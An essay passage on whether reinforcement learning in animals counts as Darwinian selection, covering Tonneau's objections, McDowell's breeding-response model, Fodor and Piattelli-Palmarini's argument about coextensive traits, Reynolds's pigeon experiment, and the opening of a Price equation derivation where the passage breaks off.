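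In the immune system, cells carry receptors of many shapes. A cell whose receptor fits an invading molecule divides many times, and its descendants inherit the receptor with small errors. Hull and colleagues regard the animal as merely a container here, because the antibodies and the invaders meet inside it. In operant learning, the interactor is the emitted behaviour, such as a press that moves a lever, and most of the interaction involves the world outside the body. Neither an immune system's changes nor a pigeon's learning passes to the next generation of animals, but this does not rule out selection, because the population that is supposed to evolve exists within one animal's lifetime.

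Hull and colleagues also say that all three processes are incredibly wasteful, and that this waste is the main reason they produce novelty. The description fits genes better than it fits Thorndike's monkey, which became much faster at opening its box after only one success.

In *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"* (Heschl, 2001), the biologist Adolf Heschl argued that operant learning is not selection in Darwin's sense, because such selection always means that living organisms propagate or disappear, while operant learning is a reorganisation within one organism. This definition rules out operant learning from the start. It also excludes the immune system, where cells do multiply at different rates. Lewontin's conditions are a fairer test because operant learning could in principle meet them.

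### Variation in a single stream of behaviour

Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, argue that it does not pass. One of their objections concerns variation. Pale and dark mice are alive in the same summer, so a biologist can count the pups of each. A pigeon, however, does one thing after another. Tonneau imagines a bird that performs the activities A, B and C in the order ABCBCACBA. Food follows the last A, and the full record then reads

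ABCBCACBAAAAAAAAAA.

He asks whether the run of ten As is selection or a lack of variation, and whether the mixed opening is variation or a lack of selection. He thinks no observation could answer either question, because variation and selection are both patterns in the same stream of behaviour.

An experiment with a second bird could answer part of this. In the existing record, the nine acts up to the food contain three of each activity, and the nine acts after it are all As. An experimenter could take a second bird with a similar opening and deliver food after a B. If that bird then kept performing B, the food would have selected the activity in Dennett's causal sense. If both birds settled on A, they would merely have become less varied. The first bird's record alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. The lack of variation at the end is compatible with selection. A mouse population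 also has no variation in colour left once selection by hawks has made every mouse dark.

It is harder to answer the related point that the pigeon's behaviour meets the third condition, inheritance, only because of how we have decided to count offspring. Biologists can count a mouse's pups without looking at their colour, so they might discover that dark mice have twice as many pups as pale mice but that the pups are no darker than any others. The fourth condition would then hold and the third would fail. With the pigeon, our only reason to call a later act the offspring of an A is that it is another A, so we could never count a later B as an A's offspring. Nothing the bird did could therefore have shown that inheritance fails.

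Defenders of the comparison have usually responded by weakening the conditions for selection. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* treats an animal's behaviour as a population whose composition changes, and lists recurrence as an element of an evolutionary process where Hull and colleagues list replication. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, likewise hold that selective processes act on variation in behaviour during an animal's life. Lewontin's conditions, as Tonneau states them, don't require the members of a population to all exist at once, so it seems fair to let a population extend through time. However, recurrence is a much weaker requirement than reproduction. High tides, for example, recur and vary in height without descending from earlier tides.

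### Responses without parents

Tonneau accepts that a parent's visible trait need not cause the same trait in its young. Red birds have red chicks because of their genes, not because the parents are red. But without the parents there would be no chicks, whether or not selection is occurring. He finds no comparable dependence in operant behaviour. Without reinforcement, an animal can perform an activity whether or not it has performed it before. When Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeon abruptly began pecking the wall, nothing could have been the parent of the first peck.

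Reinforcement makes later behaviour depend on earlier behaviour. If a pigeon gets grain for pecking on Monday, its pecks on Tuesday are partly due to Monday's pecks, together with the grain. But this dependence disappears without reinforcement. Mice go on having pups in a year without hawks, because birth and predation are separate processes, and selection occurs when predation makes some mice have more pups than others. In the pigeon's case, the grain would have to cause pecks to recur at all and also cause some to recur more than others.

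*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. It replaces parents and offspring with degrees of relatedness between repeated measurements of one individual's behaviour. A later measurement's relatedness to an earlier one is proportional to the reinforcement that accompanied the earlier one, and is zero if the supposed descendant came first. This method is consistent and may be useful for bookkeeping. But it makes relatedness a product of reinforcement, so an unreinforced act has no relatives unless one adds a separate allowance for its similarity to reinforced acts. Tonneau objected that operants, unlike mice, are related in just this way.

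Tonneau's most vivid example is a pigeon that gets food for pecking a key when the key is green but never when it is red. After enough training, the bird pecks steadily at green and not at all at red. When the key changes from red back to green, the pecking returns without having to build up again from a few early pecks. He compares this to an extinct population reappearing by spontaneous generation when the environment changes.

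The return of pecking does not refute the comparison with evolution. Poppies similarly disappear and return, with none in flower in January and many in June, because their seeds lie in the soil all winter. But anyone who makes the comparison has to say what corresponds to the seeds.

The same requirement applies if reinforcement is treated as a filter, without reproduction. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) proposed a similar view, in which principles of variation determine what an animal does in a situation before any reinforcement, and reinforcement then selectively eliminates some of that behaviour. Elimination can change a population without any births. If mice never bred, hawks that ate mostly pale mice would still leave a darker group of survivors. But a filter can only act on something that still exists, and a peck is over before the grain arrives, so whatever reinforcement eliminates or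 spares must outlast the peck.

### What lasts from one response to the next

Hull and colleagues suggested that reinforcement changes relations between stimuli and responses. On this view, the unit of selection is something like "when the key is green, peck", and it survives while the key is red. Tonneau objects that while the key is red there is neither a green key nor a peck, so the relation exists only potentially, and selection deals with actual things. Reproductive success, for example, depends on the descendants organisms actually leave, and Darwin learned from Malthus that these are far fewer than they could leave. When a reviewer complained that the idea of a potential entity was obscure, Tonneau agreed, but replied that the complaint should go to the defenders of selection, since they need the idea.

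He is too quick to dismiss dispositions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even when nobody is dropping it, and its fragility consists in how it is built. The pigeon's readiness to peck at green may also be an actual state of the pigeon. But even then, the disposition has no offspring, because training makes the bird's one disposition, "when green, peck", more likely to show itself without producing more copies of it.

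If the disposition is a state of the pigeon, the natural place to look for it is the nervous system. In 1993 John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer published a model in which reinforcement changes the strength of connections between neurons. Burgos (2001), in *A neural-network interpretation of selection in learning and behavior*, applied the terms used by Hull and colleagues to this model, with neurons as the interactors and connection strengths as the replicators. He did so partly because Hull and colleagues had defined the interactor as emitted behaviour, which leaves out Pavlovian learning, where a signal comes to produce a response whatever the animal does.

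Connections are real and they last, but Tonneau and Sokolowski reply that they do not reproduce. A network that has 10 neurons and 25 connections before reinforcement has 10 neurons and 25 connections afterwards. The same is true of machines whose training adjusts a fixed set of connections. Even if a connection's efficacy counts as copying itself by persisting from one moment to the next, reinforcement that raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 means that the environment has altered the "copy" in the useful direction. This is like a pale mouse that slowly turns dark because it lives on dark rock, and then passes the new colour on to its offspring. Tonneau and Sokolowski call it closer to directed mutation than to natural selection, and Burgos himself described change in a single connection as "inherently Lamarckian", after the naturalist who believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire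 during life.

Inheriting acquired characteristics does not by itself rule out selection. The psychologist Peter Killeen points out that Darwin allowed for it and that bacteria do it all the time. *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors* (Killeen) cites a study of 181 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes, in each of which at least 80 per cent of the genes had at some point passed between organisms rather than from parent to offspring. The bacteria acquired genes in a Lamarckian way, but they also divided, so selection could act on them and strains with useful new genes multiplied. Connections in the 1993 network change but do not divide. If many of them become stronger, the share of strong connections rises because individual connections have changed, not because any kind of connection has reproduced more than another.

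This reading belonged to the theory of selection by reinforcement, which Burgos later gave up and criticised in *Selection by reinforcement: A critical reappraisal*. The theory had extended Skinner's thesis to Pavlovian conditioning, because Pavlovian and operant conditioning interact too much to keep apart. Elsewhere he says that his version had the same flaws as Skinner's, and that the neural network had never needed it. He still works on the network. The equations for the efficacies evidently give the same results whether or not anyone regards the efficacies as replicators, so any success the network has is not evidence that selection occurs in it.

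### Numbered responses that breed

J. J. McDowell took the opposite course in 2004 and built a model in which responses actually reproduce. As Tonneau describes it, each response in an animal's repertoire is a whole number from 0 to 1023, and a class of responses is a range of these numbers. Pressing a lever, for example, might be any number from 0 to 255. Each response also has a "genotype", which is its number in ten binary digits, so response 235 has the genotype 0011101011. The program repeatedly replaces the whole repertoire, making each new response by mixing the digits of two parents. The new response may then mutate. Without reinforcement, the program picks parents at random. When food follows a response, the responses with the closest numbers become more likely to be parents.

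A very small repertoire is enough to follow one generation. Let it contain 200, 235, 610 and 900, so that two of the four responses are lever presses. The animal emits 235 and food follows. The number 200 is only 35 away from it, while 610 is 375 away and 900 is 665 away, so 235 and 200 are the likeliest parents. Their genotypes are

235 = 0011101011
200 = 0011001000

The genotypes of 235 and 200 differ in three digits, the fifth, ninth and tenth. If each digit of a child comes from one parent or the other, a child that takes its fifth and tenth digits from 235 and its ninth from 200 has the genotype 0011101001, which is 233. A child that takes only its fifth digit from 200 is 203, and one that takes only its tenth digit from 200 is 234. These parents could have eight different children, all between 200 and 235, so all of them would be presses.

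The more distant responses still have some chance of contributing to the next generation. Suppose the fourth child comes from 235 and 610, whose genotype is 1001100010. If it takes its first digit from 610 and the rest from 235, it is 747, which is not a press. Finally, suppose a mutation switches the seventh digit of 234 from 1 to 0, turning it into 226. The new repertoire is 203, 226, 233 and 747. Three of the four responses are now presses, so if the animal's next act is drawn at random from the repertoire, the chance of a press has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Mutation also keeps the repertoire from becoming uniform. A number is a press only when the first two of its ten digits are 0, so switching one digit at random turns a press into something else one time in five.

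This process appears to meet all four of Lewontin's conditions. The numbers vary, they have parents, their digits come from those parents, and some leave more offspring than others. The fourth condition is met in an odd way, though, because a number can become a parent without having had any consequences of its own. In the example, the animal never performed 200, which became a parent because food followed 235. A dark mouse does not have more pups just because a hawk overlooked another mouse of a similar colour. In the terms of Hull and colleagues, only one member of the repertoire interacts with the environment in each generation, and the program uses the result to select parents from the whole repertoire.

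McDowell's main evidence for the model is that its behaviour resembles that of real animals. In particular, it fits a curve that the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1970 for how the rate of responding depends on the rate of reinforcement. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* gives the reasoning behind the curve. Let B be the rate of the response that the experimenter is studying, R the rate of reinforcement for it, and Re the rate of reinforcement that the animal gets from everything else it does. Herrnstein assumed that the total rate of behaviour is a constant k, so that everything else occurs at the rate k − B. He also assumed that animals divide their behaviour in proportion to what it earns, which gives

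B/(k − B) = R/Re,

and solving for B gives

B = kR/(R + Re).

This curve is a hyperbola that climbs steeply at first and then flattens out towards k. Suppose k is 100 responses a minute and Re is 20 reinforcers an hour. Then 20 reinforcers an hour for pressing produce 50 presses a minute, 60 produce 75, and 180 produce only 90. Much evidence from animals supports the equation.

The fit shows that breeding among numbered responses would be enough to produce the curve, but not that any such process happens in a rat. Herrnstein reached the same equation from two assumptions about how an animal divides its behaviour, neither of which involves parents, digits or mutations. His assumptions don't specify the mechanism that produces this division, and McDowell's model is one possible mechanism. But any other mechanism that made animals divide a constant total of behaviour in the same way would fit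 the hyperbola equally well.

McDowell and Caron reported in 2007 that the model also reproduces undermatching, a finding that goes against Herrnstein's rule of proportion. When pressing one lever is rewarded four times as often as pressing another, animals typically press it less than four times as often as the other. This is better evidence than the hyperbola, since a simple rule of proportion would not produce it. A result that depended on the breeding itself would be better still. If an animal's new movements were bred from earlier ones, reinforcing two different movements might yield new ones that combined parts of both. The model is hard to test in this way because its ten digits do not stand for parts of a movement.

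Tonneau calls the model's success indisputable and says it would refute his main conclusions if the model were about behaviour. He thinks it isn't, because McDowell and colleagues call the members of the repertoire potential behaviours, and behaviours that have not occurred cannot have offspring. He suggests that the most coherent reading is that the model's numbers stand for neural events that precede behaviour. McDowell's group has encouraged this reading, writing in 2008 that evolution has installed a copy of itself in organisms' nervous systems. Simon and colleagues have a related worry about hidden responses in general. They hold that selection acts on overt behaviour, or at least through it, and that calling neural activity "behaviour" only invites confusion.

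Moving the process into the brain would be a serious problem for Skinner, who wanted an account in terms of behaviour and its consequences. It matters less for the question of whether food selects. Tonneau and Sokolowski themselves allowed in 2001 that true selection might occur somewhere in the nervous system. If neural events have parents and offspring, and food affects which of them reproduce, then food selects, and the pigeon's pecking shows the result. Evidence for this would have to come from studying nervous systems rather than counting responses.

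### Whether the comparison is false or only useless

Despite these objections, Tonneau says that he and Sokolowski criticise the comparison mainly for being trivial, not for being false. In his terms, an analogy is false if it attributes to one thing properties that only the other has, and trivial if the thing does have those properties but everyone already knew it. In both natural selection and reinforcement, something happens, something else follows, and the first thing then becomes more or less frequent. But this pattern is part of the definition of reinforcement, and psychologists had known it since Skinner's 1938 book at the latest.

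Tonneau contrasts Skinner's analogy with Darwin's. Darwin saw that farmers changed their cattle by choosing which animals to breed from, and he proposed that something similar happens in nature without a farmer. He was right, and the idea explained many facts that had no scientific explanation before. Tonneau thinks Skinner's comparison has had no such success, and that psychologists have learned much more from comparing the mind with a computer, or the persistence of behaviour with momentum.

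The two charges are compatible if they apply to different claims. Psychologists already know that reinforcement has the same pattern in time as natural selection. The claim that reinforcement meets Lewontin's conditions would be new to them, but it is false of responses because responses do not reproduce. Skinner's idea of a single causal mode needs something like this second claim.

The comparison has still been of some use. Tonneau himself mentions work by Armando Machado, who applied models of frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait does better the rarer it is, to how variable an animal's behaviour becomes. Tonneau says this works because it uses only the statistical balance that such selection reaches, and that the analogy fails whenever one needs the causes, for example to model the effect of a green or red light. Staddon and Simmelhag used parallels with evolution to support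 their separation of variation from reinforcement. That separation directs attention to where behaviour comes from before any food has followed it, which Skinner's account of superstition had largely passed over. McDowell's equations also came from the comparison. "Useless" is therefore too strong a word, though a useful analogy can still be false. The philosopher Samir Okasha observed in 2001 that being able to model a process in Darwinian terms does not make the model useful or the process Darwinian.

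*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) uses behavioural selection to explain blocking, in which an animal that has already learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that is later added to the tone. The article counts it an advantage that this explanation belongs to a wider theory that also includes evolutionary biology. This would be a real advantage if the theory described the same process in both fields. If "selection" refers to reproduction in evolutionary biology and to a change within a single animal in the study of behaviour, the theory uses the same terms for two different processes.

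Donahoe (2012), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Evolutionary Biology*, gives what is probably the best reason for continuing to speak of selection. He argues that both sciences treat complex things as the cumulative products of simple processes acting over time. Shaping is cumulative because each step builds on the last. Reinforcing a pigeon's quarter turns makes half turns common enough to reinforce, and full circles follow. This is an important resemblance to the evolution of an eye, and it holds even if pecks and turns have no offspring. But processes other than selection can also be cumulative. A lone walker in thick fog who takes back every downhill step will end up higher than any single step could have reached, without a population of walkers to select from.

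## Whether reinforcement can favour one property over another that always accompanies it

Even if food selects a pigeon's pecking, it may be unclear which property of the pecking it selects. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking a red disc marked with a white triangle. Every rewarded peck at something red is also a rewarded peck at a triangle, so we can't tell from a record of pecks and grain which property was selected. Yet when the bird is later shown a plain red disc and a triangle on black, it may peck one and ignore the other. Philosophers have raised a similar difficulty about natural selection, and two of them have concluded from it that Darwin's theory has even more serious problems than Skinner's.

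### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a toy he first described in 1984 to explain the difficulty. The toy is a closed container of balls. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. Discs with holes divide the container into levels, and the holes get smaller from top to bottom. If you turn the toy upside down, shake it, turn it upright and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

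The balls at the bottom are both small and green. In Sober's terms, there was selection of small balls and selection of green balls, because balls with either property reached the bottom and balls without it did not. But there was selection for smallness only, because the balls got through the holes due to their size, not their colour. For living things, he defines selection for a trait as occurring when the trait causes organisms in that population to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better on average, for whatever reason.

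In this toy, all the small balls are green and all the green balls are small, so the two properties are coextensive. Counting the balls at the bottom won't show which property got them there, but painting a large ball green would, because it would stay at the top. Biology has many such pairs. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and presumably only the pumping helped animals survive. A useless or even harmful gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

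### A filter without a mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini think that natural selection cannot support this distinction. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, accept that species descend from common ancestors. They deny that natural selection explains how the species came to differ, and they develop their case alongside an account of Skinner, whose theory they consider virtually identical to Darwin's. One can set out the argument as follows:

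1. Natural selection and operant conditioning each consist of a random generator of traits and a filter that keeps some of them.
2. To explain why a trait is common, a theory of this kind must say which property there was selection for, and not only what the filter kept.
3. The filter responds only to what actually happens, and coextensive properties have exactly the same record of success.
4. Whether there was selection for one of them and not the other therefore depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
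5. Only a mind with a purpose, or a law connecting one of the properties with success, could settle what would have happened.
6. The filter has no mind, and there are no such laws.
7. Therefore selection alone cannot settle which of two coextensive properties there was selection for.

On their reading of Skinner, an untrained animal randomly produces links between stimuli and responses, nearly all of them very weak, and reinforcement strengthens some of these links. In evolution, mutation supplies the variants. Neither evolution nor reinforcement can respond to what has not happened yet. A river that will dry up next week does not affect an animal's fitness now, and a reinforcement schedule that will change on Tuesday does not affect Monday's habits. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons all took to pecking the wall, which is evidence against the idea that the behaviour available for reinforcement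 is random. But the rest of the argument would hold however the behaviour was produced, as long as the process that selects it is mindless.

The step about minds comes from comparing nature with a breeder. In his earlier article *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind, and she would still choose the flowers that sold best if they had hardly any roots. Nature, unlike the grandmother, has nothing in mind. Fodor also doubts that there are laws of selection, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Some creatures benefit from being big, for example, and others from being small. He compares this with getting rich, which people have done in too many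 different ways for there to be a theory of it.

In a footnote, Fodor adds that "what is selected for" is a lot like "what is reinforced". But he and Piattelli-Palmarini say the parallel breaks down because Skinner's theory is false, while Darwin's is empty. Skinner at least said how his filter worked, by laws such as the law of effect, under which a link grows stronger the more often reinforcement follows it. They think these laws are untrue because learning involves thinking about things that have not happened. For example, a person tempted to cheat on their taxes imagines going to prison and decides against it. They say Darwin was right that evolution is mindless, but gave no workable account of how the filter favours one property over another.

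They also ask why everybody still believes Darwin if nobody believes Skinner any more. *Natural selection and operative conditioning* (2015) objects that natural selection is one of the causes of animals' capacity for operant conditioning, so refuting the theory of conditioning gives no reason to reject natural selection. The conclusion is right, but this is not the best reason for it, because if the two theories had the same logical flaw, it would not matter that one explained the origin of what the other describes. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a simpler answer in *It Got Eaten*: the theories are about different things. Trial and error may describe how populations change but only a small part of how people learn, since people can also watch others and reason. The argument about coextensive properties does not depend on Skinner's having been wrong, so it has to be judged on its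 own premises.

### Causes that counting cannot separate

Sober accepts that two traits that always occur together have the same record of success, since one becomes common exactly when the other does. But he says that this concerns only selection *of* the traits. In the toy, whether a ball fits through a hole depends on its size, not on a record of success.

Godfrey-Smith makes the same point with animals. Suppose the genes that give some members of a species a conspicuous outer colour also give a certain colour to an internal organ, which nobody ever sees. A predator spots one of these animals and eats it. It makes sense to say that the animal died because of its outer colour and that the organ's colour was irrelevant. If that is true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then there has been selection against the outer colour only, even though both colours become rarer.

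Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that such a claim depends on what would have happened to an animal with one colour and not the other, whereas selection is an actual process that possibilities cannot affect. Godfrey-Smith replies that the statement about what would have happened summarises what we learned by looking at what the colours do. Sober similarly replies that saying a woman fell because she slipped may imply that she would not have fallen otherwise, but the slip was still an actual event.

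The idea that only a mind could settle the matter rests on a point of logic. Bob may think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is bright, although both are Venus. Philosophers call a statement intensional if replacing one expression with another for the same thing can make a true statement false. Statements about what people think or intend are often intensional, and so are statements about selection for a property. In the ball example, there was selection for being small but not for being green, although the small balls were also the green ones. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out that some ordinary causal statements are intensional too. A ball fell through the hole because it was small, not because it was green. That statement is intensional but doesn't imply that the hole has a mind, so the intensionality of statements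 about selection doesn't show that selection requires one.

Even when a person does the selecting, his intention is at best one piece of evidence about which trait his choices depend on. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, notes that a breeder may sincerely say he selects for curly tails while unknowingly choosing the larger curly tails over the smaller ones. To find out what he was selecting for, one would have to offer him dogs that had one trait without the other.

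There also seem to be laws of the kind that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say do not exist. Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose 20 females and 80 males mate at random and have 200 young. Every young animal has one mother and one father, so females average 10 young each and males average 2.5. A parent that produces a daughter can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from her as from a son. If daughters take no more resources to rear than sons, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any population with too many males that meets the same conditions, including populations that have never existed, so the model covers what would happen as well as what did. Sober thinks that such a model, carefully stated, is a mathematical truth. Either mathematical truths can be laws, in which case there are laws of selection, or something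 other than a law can settle what would have happened.

In their replies to critics in the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that mathematical models show what follows from idealised assumptions but do not reveal causal mechanisms. Fisher's model leaves out how a parent comes to have more daughters. But their argument required only that there be no general truths about which traits would do better under which conditions, and the model provides one. The response-deprivation formula is comparable in psychology, although some of its predictions are wrong, so it is at best a rough law.

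*Against Darwinism* discusses a version of the toy in which round red pebbles pass through round holes, and Fodor grants that the device's structure makes it sort by shape. Sober asks why the structure of an animal and its surroundings could not do the same. Fodor distinguishes the two cases because natural selection involves competition, whereas the device would treat a pebble the same way if it were the only one. But a hawk would also spot a pale mouse if it were the only one. Competition affects whether pale mice become a smaller share of the population, but it does not determine which property got each of them eaten.

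By the time of the book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had added that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a prospector wants the large pieces and a cook wants the fine flour. Sober agrees that someone has to say whether reaching the bottom of the toy counts as winning. But the toy selects for a size and not a colour, whichever end counts. In nature, the standard is survival and reproduction, so nobody needs to decide what counts as winning.

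### What remains of the argument

Sober takes Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book to claim that there is never selection for one but not the other of two coextensive traits. They deny this. In their replies, they call it preposterous to suggest that there is no fact about which trait causes success, and they accept that polar bears are white partly because white bears more often escaped notice. They object that the theory of natural selection cannot identify which trait it was. Scientists can remove one trait and see whether the animal still does well, but they say natural selection cannot run experiments or look inside an animal and can only respond to correlations.

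Godfrey-Smith says that once we know that one trait helped animals to survive and the other did nothing, there is no further question about whether selection could detect the difference. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's complaint that it could not treats selection as something beyond animals living, dying and having young. They accuse Darwinians who write about Mother Nature of the same mistake.

The general theory of natural selection is not enough to show which trait helped the bears. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves observe that the law of gravity yields a prediction about the moon only when one adds facts about the moon. Explaining white fur likewise requires facts about snow, seals and eyesight.

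Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a better objection to Sober's definition. Biologists say that animals have a trait because there was selection for it. If "selection for" only means that the trait caused success, this explanation seems to reduce to saying that the trait caused success because it caused success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini see the same mistake in psychologists who defended the law of effect by making it true by definition. But biologists are trying to explain why mice are dark today, not why dark fur helped. The explanation would be that dark fur hid earlier mice from hawks and that their pups inherited it, and either claim could be false. Meehl gave a similar answer to the charge that the law of effect is circular.

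A review of the book in The New York Review of Books mentions a minority of biologists who are content to show that an inherited difference brings an advantage, without asking why. Harnad recommends experiments for those who do want to know the cause. If fast foxes always have smooth tails, biologists can alter one trait without the other and see which affects the foxes' success. Geneticists do this when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together, then the other, then both. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini would answer that geneticists have minds and evolution does not. That is true, but the experiment reveals a difference that existed before anyone tested for it.

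Harnad says the same is true of learning. If a trainer rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle, the animal may be choosing by colour, by shape or by both, and further tests will show which. He is right about that, but the tests don't show why the trainer gave the reward. Offering the trained animal a green square and a red triangle shows only what its choices now depend on, whereas disabling a gene shows which trait caused the animals' success.

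### Two pigeons and a red triangle

George Reynolds carried out the classic test of this kind in 1961. Vila and Monroy (2015) describe it in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck a key. In some three-minute periods the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecks occasionally produced food, which became available about once every three minutes on average. In other three-minute periods the key showed a white circle on a green background, and pecks never produced food. After six sessions Reynolds presented the four elements separately, without food, showing the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and the green with no figure.

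Both birds had been trained with the same two displays under the same schedule, and red and the triangle had always appeared together. After training, one bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red. Neither pecked much at the circle or the green, and the bird that responded to red did not peck at the triangle or the circle at all.

This result helps explain Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's verdict that Skinner's theory is false rather than empty. If the strength of a link depended only on how often reinforcement had followed it, red and the triangle should have gained equal control over each bird's pecking, because food had followed pecks at each equally often. That is a definite prediction, and Reynolds's results contradicted it. Skinner also held that an animal attends to an aspect of a stimulus if changing that aspect changes its behaviour. This definition of attention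 fits what Reynolds found, but it does not predict which aspect a bird will attend to.

Reynolds tested only two birds, and later experiments did not fully agree with his result. Farthing and Hearst in 1970, and Kendall and Mills in 1979, found that pigeons were more sensitive to the colour than to the shape. *Attention in the pigeon* (Wilkie and Masson, 1976) used the same triangle and circle on the same backgrounds, and Vila and Monroy report that its birds also favoured colour when tested without food. But when food was available again, the speed at which the birds learned about the elements showed that both colour and shape had some control over pecking. Kendall and Mills also found that their birds pecked less at the colour that had been followed by food when it appeared with the figure that never had been, so the birds must have learned something about shape. A bird that ignores the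 triangle on its own may therefore still have learned something about it, and Reynolds's all-or-nothing result probably understates what his birds learned about the property they ignored.

More recent evidence also supports the view that individuals differ. In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One particular circle always had a colour from the pattern's category. Of the other four, three had colours from that category and one had a colour from the opposite category. None of these four was reliable alone, but the majority of them always indicated the correct category. A bird could therefore choose correctly every time by using either the reliable circle or the majority of the other four.

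All six birds reached 90 per cent correct, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The experimenters then replaced some of the circles with blanks. The birds averaged 80 per cent correct with only the reliable circle left, and 58 per cent with only the other four, where guessing would give 50. According to a statistical model fitted to each bird's choices, one pigeon attended only to the reliable circle and another mostly to it, while the remaining four attended to several circles. Accuracy on the training patterns alone would not have revealed these differences.

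### What produced the food and what the bird responds to

In Reynolds's experiment, neither the colour nor the shape produced the food. The apparatus displayed both whenever the food schedule was running. If a sensor that responds only to red light switched on the feeder circuit, pecks could produce food only when the key was red. The displays, pecks and food could still be exactly the same as before, and one bird could still come to peck at triangles and the other at red.

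In this case, the red caused the reinforcement for both birds. An experimenter could confirm this by removing each element in turn, since pecks would still produce food without the triangle but not without the red. Sober's account of "selection for" applies here without difficulty. The birds differ, however, in which property their later pecking depends on. One of them has learned to respond to the triangle, which did nothing to produce its food. Since both birds had the same history of reinforcement on the compound, that history cannot have determined which element each would respond to.

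The same gap can arise with properties of the movement. Suppose a rat always presses a lever with its left paw, but the feeder releases food whenever the lever moves, whichever paw moves it. The rat may still have learned to push down with its left paw near the lever, and one would find this out only by putting the lever where that paw could not reach it. Skinner's definition of an operant determines what counts as a press, but not what this rat will do. The same could apply to two motives that lead to identical behaviour throughout training.

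This gap arises when a way of responding evolves, but not when the trait is the colour of an animal's fur, because fur is not a response to anything. Fodor's favourite example is a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, nearly all the small black things in the air are flies, so snapping at flies and snapping at small black things have the same results. He concludes that we cannot tell from natural selection what the frog is snapping at. However, why snapping helped the frog's ancestors and what this frog's snapping depends on are separate facts. Snapping helped the ancestors because flies are food, and it would not have helped them if the black things had been lead pellets. An experiment can test whether this frog's snapping depends on a thing's being food or on its being small and black. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its snapping evidently depends on how the thing looks. So Fodor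 is right that a history of success does not determine what the frog's behaviour depends on, but it does not follow that there is no fact about why the snapping succeeded.

Blocking is evidence that earlier learning is one influence on which property an animal responds to. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise signalled an electric shock, then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. When he later presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, while rats that had met the noise and light only in combination feared it. Both groups had the same evidence about the light from the combined trials, but only the first had already learned what the noise meant. The shocks came whatever the rats did, so the experiment concerns Pavlovian learning. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Some determiners of attention*, Johnson and colleagues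 found something similar in 1968 with pigeons that had to peck. The birds first learned to peck at a single colour or shape, and when it later appeared with a new element, they pecked most at the part they already knew.

A defender of Skinner could use blocking to argue that Reynolds's two birds may have differed because of something that happened to them before the experiment, in which case their complete histories of reinforcement would explain the difference. No one can rule this out for two birds in 1961, and the six pigeons of Castro and colleagues had all taken part in other studies. But the defender then has to give up the claim that the food in the experiment selected the response to red or to the triangle, and rely instead on earlier events that nobody recorded. This defence has the same weakness as blaming a failure of training on an interfering response that nobody has seen.

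Which property gains more control also depends on the stimuli. Vila and Monroy had four students search a computer screen for a hidden exit from a collapsing Maya temple. In training, two cues marked the exit, the right angle of a triangle and a purple symbol next to it. All four students came to rely more on the symbol than on the angle. In a second experiment, the experimenters changed the colour of the symbols, and the angle had more control than the symbol. The two cues were equally good guides to the exit in both experiments, so their usefulness cannot explain the change.

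Testing can change what an animal responds to. Two of the pigeons in Castro and colleagues' experiment at first concentrated on one of the less reliable circles. They began to peck at the reliable one only after the first tests with missing circles, even though any choice on those tests was followed by food. The researchers think that seeing the circles separately was crucial. If so, animals may learn from the tests themselves, and the first few test trials are better evidence of what they had learned before than the later ones.

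Reinforcement can favour red over triangles once each appears without the other. In a second experiment by Reynolds, pecks at the triangle produced food when a side lamp was green, and pecks at red produced food when it was yellow. The influence of the key's colour on pecking then came to depend on the yellow lamp. But as long as every red key has a triangle on it and every triangle is on red, a bird that responds only to triangles gets just as much food as one that responds only to red, so nothing in its training will correct it.

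## What the Price equation says about reinforcement

When two properties always occur together, records of success cannot show which one caused it, but they can show how closely a trait was associated with success. In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to unequal success and a part due to everything else. Several psychologists have since used it to express Skinner's comparison mathematically.

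Let z be the value of the trait in a parent, w the number of its offspring, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. Write E for an average over all the parents, and w̄ and z̄ for the averages of w and z. The offspring's average value is the total of their values divided by their number:

new average = E(w(z + Δz))/w̄.

Multiplying by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides gives

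w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so this is the same as

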